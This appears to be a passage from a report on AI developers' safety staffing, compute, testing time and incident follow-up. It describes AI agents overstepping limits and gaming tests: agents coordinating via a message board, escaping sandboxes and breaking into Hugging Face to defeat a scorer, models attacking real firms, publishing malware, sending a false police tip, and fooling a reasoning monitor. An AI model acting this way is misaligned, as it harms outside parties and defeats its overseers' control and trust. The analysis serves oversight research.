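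Executives outside safety also left OpenAI after short terms. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, started in December 2025 and announced in August that she was leaving. Her eight months in the post are almost exactly the average for a head of Preparedness. The former chief operating officer and the head of the applications business also left their jobs that summer. One person familiar with the changes told Axios that OpenAI was overdue in removing underperforming leaders, while others described burnout and anxiety to the Financial Times. The short terms of safety leaders are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI treats safety staff worse than other staff.

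Short tenures may still do more damage in safety than in sales, because unfinished safety work is harder to notice. Everyone will know within a quarter if sales have fallen short of the revenue target a new sales chief inherited, but if a new head of Preparedness inherits a half-built test and drops it, nobody will notice until a model does what the test was meant to detect.

In October David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety systems team and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. That is at least one launch every three and a half months on average, so a typical head of Preparedness would have seen about two during their tenure. Robinson wrote that OpenAI was not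 taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it holds models back when it needs to slow down, as it had done with GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

Robinson's testimony deserves weight because he did the work for years and helped write the framework. But he objected to the company's culture and didn't claim that OpenAI had pushed him out or taken his staff. Some departures had other causes, such as the dismissals of three OpenAI researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* mentions. A count that combines these dismissals with resignations over safety and departures for better offers doesn't measure any one thing.

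#### Madry's return

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to study how AI could change the economy. In October he announced his return, writing that AI progress had entered a different phase in which safety had to become a central priority. He was to work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace of AI progress and what it should mean for the company's strategy. Altman wrote that Madry had agreed to do this at the company's request.

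The appointment could partly address the objection that nobody sees the whole risk, since Pachocki's questions cover biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. It also brings back the person who set up the original team. But according to Infobae, neither man gave Madry's formal title, and it isn't clear that he has any staff or any say over releases. An influential adviser without a defined post can do a great deal while the chief scientist wants to listen, but leaves very little for a successor to take over.

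### Closures and survivors at other developers

Microsoft moved safety staff into product teams before OpenAI did. Its ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in a reorganisation in October 2022, leaving about seven, and closed the team in March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported. An executive had told the team that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Former members said that their job had been to show product designers how to apply the company's general principles, and that nobody else was doing it.

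Despite the closure, Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes those principles, and the total number of people working on responsible AI rose. In May 2023 the company counted nearly 350, 129 of them full time. A year later it counted more than 400, over half of them full time. These are Microsoft's own figures, and "responsible AI" can cover many kinds of work. Most of the people in the first count also had other duties, and the responsible AI part of such a role is the first to be dropped when a product is late.

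Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, and Meta said they would continue to work on responsible development. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Several departments and the company's chief ethicist had reviewed the rules, and there is no way to know whether the Responsible AI team would have seen or stopped them had it still existed.

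Both leaders of Google's Ethical AI team left after a dispute over a research paper, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell two months later. Google kept the team and put it under a new executive. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google was splitting up another group, which reviewed new projects against the company's AI principles, and moving most of the group's staff to the trust and safety department.

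Google DeepMind also has the clearest example of growth. In August 2024 the leaders of its AGI safety and alignment team wrote in a post that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, a total of about 90% in about 20 months. The post was meant partly to attract recruits, and a larger team doesn't necessarily have more influence over a launch. But the growth got far less press attention than any of the closures above.

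Anthropic has lost safety leaders but has not closed a safety team on the scale of Superalignment. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern people's actions under pressure. Sam McCandlish, the first Responsible Scaling Officer, served for about a year before Jared Kaplan replaced him in 2024. McCandlish's tenure was longer than that of any head of Preparedness, and Anthropic named his successor when it announced the change. The company has also hired people from safety teams that closed at other developers, including Leike.

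xAI shows how much departures can matter when a team is tiny. In January 2026 CNN reported that three members of its small safety staff had left in the preceding weeks. At the time xAI's chatbot, Grok, was producing sexualised images of real people at users' request. The timing doesn't prove that the exits caused the failure, and people may have left because they could see it coming. The *AI Safety Index* panel's failure to find a meaningful safety team there came six months later. At a developer with hundreds of safety researchers, three resignations would hardly register.

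In most of these cases the company moved people into product or research teams and promised that their work would continue. Outsiders can rarely check whether it did. Microsoft's totals come closest to being evidence, but they don't show how many people still do the ethics and society team's work.

### Counting the teams that last

News about safety teams is biased toward closures, because a team that continues the same work for another year isn't news. If AI developers had 20 safety teams between them, and each had a 15% chance of closing in any year, about eight would have closed after three years and twelve would remain. A newspaper reader would have seen eight closures and no survivors, the same as if the industry had started with eight teams and closed them all. These numbers are invented, since nobody publishes a full list of teams.

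OpenAI's history has the same problem. The table of its four teams leaves out the safety systems department, which has had at least three leaders since 2023 but has never closed, and the Safety Advisory Group, which has existed since the first framework. Both have kept their names while people and duties moved around within them. Whether a team or department keeps its name therefore does not show whether its original work continues.

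Companies could make this much easier to judge. Under the Basel Committee's principles, a bank should disclose the departure of its chief risk officer. An AI developer could do the same for the heads of its main safety teams, and state how long any vacancy has lasted. When it closes a team, it could publish the team's unfinished commitments and name the manager now responsible for each. OpenAI's ten months without a head of Preparedness would then have been public from the start, and its August denial would have been easy to confirm.

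Disclosure would let competitors learn whom to recruit, and it might lead a company that dislikes announcing closures to formally keep a team that has no staff. A private check would avoid both problems. A year after any reorganisation, the board's safety committee could pick ten tasks the old team was working on and ask who is doing each one now, how many hours a week they spend on it, and what they have finished.

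## Staff, computing power and testing time for safety at AI developers

AI developers publish little about how many people work on safety, how much computing power they get, or how long they have to test each model, so outsiders can't easily check whether a safety team's work continues after the team is closed. Most of the evidence comes from one columnist's count, a survey, leaks and the companies' own statements. It is stronger on computing power and testing time than on staff numbers, and weakest on whether resources meant for safety are diverted.

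### Counting safety staff

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people were working to make AI safe, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The exact figures are second-hand, and the summary of Mint's syndicated version, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, confirms only "just a few hundred people".

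For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to list the teams that mainly do technical safety research and to give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" staff, all working on the safety of current products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes, and the published answers include none from Google DeepMind to this question.

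Team names can also be misleading. Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that when The New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, which concerns the risk that AI could wipe out or disempower humanity, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Counting staff under that label would have given zero, yet OpenAI's survey answer listed eight subteams and projects, several of which study how to detect or control a model that works against its developers.

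### How the definition changes the count

An invented company with 2,000 employees shows how much depends on who counts as safety staff.

| Group added to the count | People in the group | Running total | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on long-term safety problems | 30 | 30 | 1.5% |
| Testers of dangerous capabilities | 30 | 60 | 3% |
| Engineers who build filters and monitors | 60 | 120 | 6% |
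| Investigators of misuse and incidents | 80 | 200 | 10% |
| Staff who adjust models' behaviour after initial training | 140 | 340 | 17% |

The company's share could truthfully be reported as 1.5% by a critic or 17% by its press office. The last group counted also does product work. If its members spend a quarter of their time on safety, they add the equivalent of 35 full-time people, and the share is about 12%.

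Real counts also differ because they cover different groups. In August 2024, Kokotajlo gave Fortune a figure of about 16 people at OpenAI. Olson's figure of about 200, 19 months later, covered a much broader group, though the company may well have hired safety staff in between.

The share of staff working on safety also depends on how many people a company employs in other roles. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's job advertisements in March 2026, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. Research roles made up 12% of Anthropic's advertisements and 7% of OpenAI's. If Olson's four companies hired 3,000 salespeople and the rest of their staff stayed the same, their safety share would fall from 3.4% to 2.7%.

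Job advertisements are a poor guide to the work people already do. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and a team with many openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. The numbers can also be small. OpenAI had about 50 openings in research, out of roughly 700 in total (its 21 openings for work on its own chips made up 3% of its advertisements). Denain and Hutcheson didn't separate safety roles from other research, so their figures can't show whether safety hiring kept up with sales.

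A third approach is to count publications. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to judge from their titles whether 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind were about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, despite Anthropic's reputation for prioritizing safety. But a reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke hadn't included.

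Another reader made a more basic objection, that companies rarely publish the research that improves their main models. A company that did 90 secret projects on capabilities and 10 published ones on safety would appear to do only safety research. Google DeepMind's share is biased the other way, because the company publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its chatbots. Finke had warned at the outset that the measurement, though accurate, had a dubious connection to the real question.

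### How many people are enough

There is no agreed ratio of safety staff to other staff, and it is hard to derive one from other fields. The Australian forces had about 30 full-time lessons staff for 57,000 uniformed personnel, or 0.05%. Olson's figure of 3.4% is more than 60 times higher, but the work is so different that the comparison doesn't show that AI developers staff safety generously.

The ratio of safety staff to total staff is also the wrong measure for much of the work. The need for safety staff depends less on a company's size than on how many models it builds, how quickly it changes them and how dangerous they are. A company with 300 employees that trains a model capable of designing a virus needs about as many testers as a company with 3,000 that trains the same model. If the task takes 50 testers, they make up 17% of the small company's staff and 1.7% of the large one's.

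AI makes headcounts even less informative. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) states that the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. Ten researchers who can run thousands of automated experiments may achieve more than fifty who can't. But someone has to decide whether to believe the results, and that work may grow with the number of experiments.

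Unfinished work is a better sign of a shortage. A developer could count the tests it planned but dropped, the alerts nobody investigated in time and the overdue repairs. If the backlog grows even when there is no emergency, the team is too small for its tasks or has the wrong tasks. The Future of Life Institute collected slightly similar information when it asked companies how far they had implemented their own safety frameworks. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. OpenAI's answer might reflect a lack of staff, but the companies assessed themselves, and those that promised less had less to implement.

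Olson's count shows that the number of safety staff is small enough for a few dozen departures or reassignments to matter, but it doesn't establish that the number is too small. The companies could easily correct the count if it is badly wrong.

### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

AI safety researchers need computing power as well as staff. They train small models to see how a fault develops, run large models thousands of times to find rare failures, and use other models to check the results. Without enough chips, they can propose a method but can't test whether it works on the systems that matter.

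OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The team lasted ten months. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave it the promised resources, and Jan Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

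The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, an amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. For it to equal 2% of the new total, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow tenfold in ten months. OpenAI could argue that it had four years to deliver, but equal monthly deliveries would have given the team about 4% of the 2023 total by the time it closed, at least twice the reported figure. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what it allocated.

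The age of the hardware also matters. Suppose a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each new chip does four times the work of an old one. A team that receives 20 old chips has 20% of the chips but only 8% of the computing power. If the company had promised the team 20% of its chips without specifying which ones, this allocation would keep the promise.

Superalignment's leaders had little power to enforce the promise, even though one of them, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The executives who had made the promise also decided who got the chips, and product teams could point to waiting customers. The gains from a launch appear within days, while research on controlling much more capable AI may not produce benefits for years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that the chips would go where managers can measure the return. Researchers who objected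 could complain to the people who had turned them down, or leave. Leaving is a risky way to enforce a promise because the team may then close, as this one did.

#### A rule that reserves computing power

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI began to require automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs and tests in which its more capable models use tools. The monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that they need about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor, although this varies a lot.

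The percentage happens to match the one promised to Superalignment, but the computing power is allocated differently. Superalignment had to ask for its share. With monitoring, a research manager who wants to use 100 chips to run a model must find about 20 more for the monitors, or the work can't go ahead. Monitoring therefore grows in proportion to activity, without the safety department having to argue for more computing power each time.

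This rule doesn't replace what Superalignment lost, because it covers guarding today's models and not research on future ones. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused many research workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, and it chose to move safety and alignment work first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this period as a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI made this choice just after a public failure, so it is weak evidence of what the company will do when a profitable launch competes for the same chips.

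The 2023 promise to Superalignment specified an amount of computing power without a timetable, so executives could delay providing it indefinitely. A developer could make such a promise more binding by stating it as an amount of computing time per quarter on a named generation of chips. Unused time would carry over. Product managers could borrow time only with the approval of someone outside the research and product departments, and the board's safety committee would receive the figures. These conditions are the equivalent of protected time for staff.

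### Time for testing

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. According to The Verge, a company representative told the Post that this was "just not the best way to do it" and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The company's partial concession makes this stronger evidence than most complaints about testing.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to TechCrunch (2025), OpenAI also launched its deep research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, released GPT-4.1 without one, and in December 2024 published test results for a different version of a model from the one customers received. When a report is late, outsiders can't examine the tests before people start using the product, though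 the tests themselves may have been done on time and well.

OpenAI pointed to automation in its defence. According to AINews's account of the 2025 framework, the company was updating models more often, frequently without a major new training run, so it expanded the automated tests that could keep pace and kept expert "deep dives" alongside them. Repeating six months of manual work after every small update would make little sense.

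An invented example shows both the strength and the limit of this argument. Suppose a person testing a model by hand takes four weeks on average to find a certain flaw, and is equally likely to come across it at any moment. The chance of finding it within t weeks is

1 − e^(−t/4)

That gives a 22% chance of finding the flaw after one week, 39% after two and more than 99% after six months. If automation makes the search ten times faster, the chance after one week rises to 92%. But this helps only with flaws that the automated tests can recognise. For a flaw that nobody has thought to test for, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update of 2025, the chance after one week is still 22%.

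The timing of tests can matter as much as their length. Two developers told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release was more than two weeks. The other answer options included more than three weeks and more than five. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished only after many of its own teams were using the model. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final tests and the release. Small changes may be harmless, but a developer that makes them after testing must either repeat the tests or rely on the earlier results.

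#### Slower releases in 2026

By November 2026 OpenAI was giving a very different account, acknowledging in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements slow releases. It now asks for evidence in the form of a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the statement, adds that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September after one of them got around restrictions on its internet access.

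The delays hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026). OpenAI has since cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI has some reason to emphasise this disadvantage, since it wants its rivals to accept the same limits.

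It is also unclear how much of the delay gave testers more time. The 11-day halt interrupted their work because it stopped evaluations as well as training. Safety staff may have spent those days on necessary repairs to the company's defences rather than on examining the next model. To show that testing time has recovered since 2024, OpenAI could publish the dates on which testers and customers received the final version of each model. A minimum interval between those dates would protect testing time, provided that it restarted after any significant change to the model.

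### Launch work and diversion

Safety staff at AI developers do a lot of work for launches. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page recently listed eight new safety documents, including reports on an image generator and a model for cybersecurity, and several additions to earlier reports. Each document requires staff to run tests and write up the results.

David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead until October 2026, oversaw such reports for 12 launches in three and a half years. Assuming each report occupied a small team for six weeks, they took about 40% of the team's time, and twice as many launches would take about 80%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt that he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that the speed of events made this nearly impossible.

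Robinson complained that the launches left too little room for improving how the company worked. Launch reports were his job, so his experience isn't evidence of diversion in the strict sense.

Incident response also takes up safety researchers' time. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert people in the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI hasn't published the number of alerts, and a good system may produce very few. If there were 50 a week and each took three people half an hour, they would take up 75 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. Even if alerts are rare, a researcher who has to leave a difficult experiment loses more than the half hour.

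For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed technology company staff whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development. The interviewees struggled to get attention in workplaces organised around product launches, and their results were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from knowledge and from the colleagues they relied on. These findings closely fit the theory of measured and unmeasured work. But a qualitative study can't show how common the problems are, and the interviewees were not the researchers who now test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

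Other accounts are vaguer. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a US government-commissioned report that found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter to colleagues at Anthropic, covered in Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), mentioned pressures "to set aside what matters most" but didn't describe a particular task or decision. Both accounts suggest that staff felt pressure, but neither shows that managers reassigned anyone.

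There is therefore little direct evidence that AI developers divert safety staff to product work. None of these accounts identifies a researcher whom a manager took off a safety project to finish a product, or records how many hours a team lost this way. The Australian audit traced named posts that the services had emptied for "higher priority positions", but nothing comparable exists for an AI company. Confidentiality may partly explain the lack of evidence. Outright diversion may also be uncommon because so much launch work already falls within the safety teams' mandate.

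#### When product safety is part of the job

Suppose two researchers at the same company spend a month building a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with cyberattacks. One is on the safeguards team and was hired to build such filters. The other is on a team that studies how models might deceive their developers, and stopped an experiment to help. The second researcher's time looks more like it was diverted from their team's work, but that depends on how broadly the company wrote the team's mandate. A mandate to "make our models safe" would cover any safety task, including the filter.

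There are good reasons to include product safety in the mandate. Filters and monitors protect people who are using AI now, and attacks by real users reveal weaknesses that researchers may not have imagined. A method for detecting deception is also of little use until someone builds it into a product. A safety department that refused all work on launches would lose much of its influence over them.

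Urgent safety work can displace slower safety work, just as operations can displace prevention. If this happens at every launch, a company may do less research on the hardest problems even as it employs more safety staff every year, so headcount alone can be misleading. The Future of Life Institute's survey question is useful here because it asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking research, though hardly any gave numbers.

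A developer could check whether launch work is displacing safety research by setting an intended split for each post, for example 70% research and 30% launch support, and asking staff to record roughly how they spent each month. The records should separate launch support, incident response and longer-term research. A researcher who spends 60% of one month on a launch may be responding sensibly to an emergency. If the average over a year is also 60%, the company should either hire more people for launches or acknowledge that it has changed the job.

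## How AI developers learn from their own incidents

AI developers can sometimes stop a misbehaving model within minutes. To learn from the incident, someone then has to find the cause, choose a remedy, get other teams to adopt it and check that it worked. Developers have published a good deal about how they respond to incidents but much less about who does this follow-up work.

### Emergency plans

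For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which of five emergency measures they had:

- the ability to return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year
- the ability to restrict quickly what a model can do, also tested in the past year
- at least one live drill in the past year
- a written plan with a threshold for starting an emergency response, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
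- round-the-clock contacts in government for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats

Z.ai ticked all five options. OpenAI ticked none and wrote instead that it could withdraw or restrict models worldwide, had response leads and on-call staff, and had "integrated lessons learned into our formal plans". It didn't mention a drill. Anthropic replied with links to its policies. The published answers to this question include none from Google DeepMind or Meta.

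These answers are hard to compare because ticking a box takes less effort than writing a description, and nobody checked either. All five measures also concern stopping harm, so a company could have them all without employing anyone to check six months later whether the cause of the harm is gone.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. About a week earlier, a team at OpenAI had seen early signs of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, but the people who later handled a related emergency didn't know about those signs.

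### The over-flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released its over-flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It detected the problem in only about three days because ChatGPT's users could easily see it and complained at once. In its survey answer, OpenAI cited this withdrawal as an example of its emergency measures working.

OpenAI later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. None of its tests before release measured flattery. OpenAI promised to add such a test, to let some users try new versions early, and to block launches over problems it couldn't yet measure well. It didn't publicly make any one person responsible for these commitments.

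In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored nearly three times better on a test for flattery than the version of GPT-4o then in use. That version no longer contained the faulty update, so the improvement went beyond undoing the mistake. Although OpenAI scored the test itself, this is the closest of the three cases to a lesson learned, because the company found a cause, changed the training and measured the original problem again.

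OpenAI's promise to block launches over poorly measured problems is harder to check. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later is consistent with that promise, but by then the company had alignment tests to support the decision.

### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each running copy of a model, or "agent", was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some agents left one another messages in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the same service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

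OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice, according to the company's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
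| 5 July | The service had failed, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it | They rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and by 20 July had linked its agents to the attack |

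OpenAI first suspected its own models nine days after the first break-in and 69 days after the first message between agents. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. The alert on 19 July was partly luck, because it came from agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The observations in May and June were accurate and came from people close to the work. In NATO's process, they would have gone into a shared system where the July responders could find them. The agents had such a system, and for those few weeks they passed on their discoveries more reliably than the company's staff did. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over six days in July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and newcomers could build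 on what earlier agents had discovered.

#### A repair that lasted less than two days

OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online early on 6 July. Agents soon tried three times to reach outside addresses through it and failed, so the repair would have seemed successful to anyone who checked that afternoon. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route, and later that day they set up a new message board.

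The responders treated the problem as a compromised server, a familiar emergency with a standard repair. They found and closed the weakness that had given agents control. If they had also asked why the agents took control, they might have found that many were stuck on tasks they couldn't solve. It would be harsh to expect that analysis within two days of an outage, but OpenAI restarted the tests before anyone had done it, and its report doesn't identify who approved the restart.

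### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists several causes. Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. Agents rarely gave up, even though 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also adopted goals from one another. Neither the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products nor its monitors of models' reasoning were running on these tests. The company admitted weaknesses in how it had escalated early warnings.

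OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass off the answers as legitimately obtained. Hiding the solutions better wouldn't have removed that motive, but removing impossible tasks or rewarding agents for reporting that they were stuck might have. OpenAI now says it is training its models to report when they are stuck.

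By late August OpenAI had put some remedies into effect, including monitors that page staff and stricter isolation for tests. It was still developing a tool to halt tests across all its systems, and had yet to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. These unfinished remedies address what went wrong in late May and on 27 June. OpenAI was also still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and this work lagged behind the technical repairs.

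#### Who is responsible

During the emergency, teams from across OpenAI reported to its executives, with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI (2026) announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. The technical report adds that the remedies went through the company's usual safety governance, which includes the Safety Advisory Group.

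The published plan doesn't assign each remedy to a named person or team with a deadline. A problem without a named owner isn't yet a lesson identified in the strict sense. OpenAI may well have assigned owners privately, but outsiders can't tell whether a late remedy is anyone's fault. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer make one senior safety employee formally accountable for its response to outside assessors' findings, publish a plan and report its progress. These measures would work equally well for a company's own investigations.

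#### Whether the remedies work

OpenAI tested some of its remedies against the original problem. It concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that giving a model the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

The monitors' result is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make them better at spotting this type of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers knew nothing about.

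People may also fail to act on a monitor's alert. On 27 June the alert worked and responders identified the message board, but on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI could test its new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity with unannounced drills, using safe, staged incidents to trigger real alerts at three in the morning. Its August reports don't describe any such drills.

The remedies were tested in September, when OpenAI's restrictions on internet access failed again. OpenAI responded with an 11-day halt, a much more cautious response than in June. METR's investigators can't determine how well the new process works, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope.

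### Anthropic's search for similar incidents

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all such tests that day and found three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified its testing partner, Irregular, and began contacting the three organisations affected. By 30 July, when it published its account, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

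In all three incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it identified the target as real.

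The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took up to three months to find them. In August it found a fourth, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Its first search had missed a set of records, which staff found while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

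#### A corrected explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the company took this at face value.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model said more often that it might cause real harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

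Publishing a quick account and correcting it later seems better than waiting six weeks to warn anyone. This works only if someone has time to return to the case after public attention has faded. If Anthropic had stopped working on the case in July, it might have sealed its test environments without addressing the models' behaviour.

The company also tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 environments that models had exploited, or could exploit, by cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this model was willing to break out of a simulated test and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding cheating leads to this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show that this caused the incidents.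 Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

#### Remedies that passed and failed

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests, moved the riskiest to more secure environments, and added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions. It asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment has no internet access, and to confirm that each task is solvable. It also asked them to tell models what they must not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of just telling them that they have no access.

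The company then checked whether several protections would have caught the incidents.

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, a public model | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Filters on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
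| New monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The monitor in the last row failed because it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning and wrongly treated the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's researchers had made much the same mistake in July. Anthropic wrote that it was working on a more robust monitor. Anthropic's newer models had improved but still failed often. In one simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

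Anthropic had already made a large effort to prevent security failures. In the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions for each team to meet before returning to its old job. Companies usually move staff in the other direction. Anthropic's effort still overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, so the extra staff didn't help there.

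#### A false tip to the police

In October Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

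Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal. The delay matters more than this tip, because a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person long before the company noticed. Anthropic's September search had ruled out other cases as severe as the first four, but not less severe ones.

The company responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is easier to verify than a change in a model's character, since an engineer can check whether a connection exists. But it makes some tests less realistic, so managers will probably want to restore access eventually, and someone will need to remember why the company cut it off.

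### Whether the same failures keep happening

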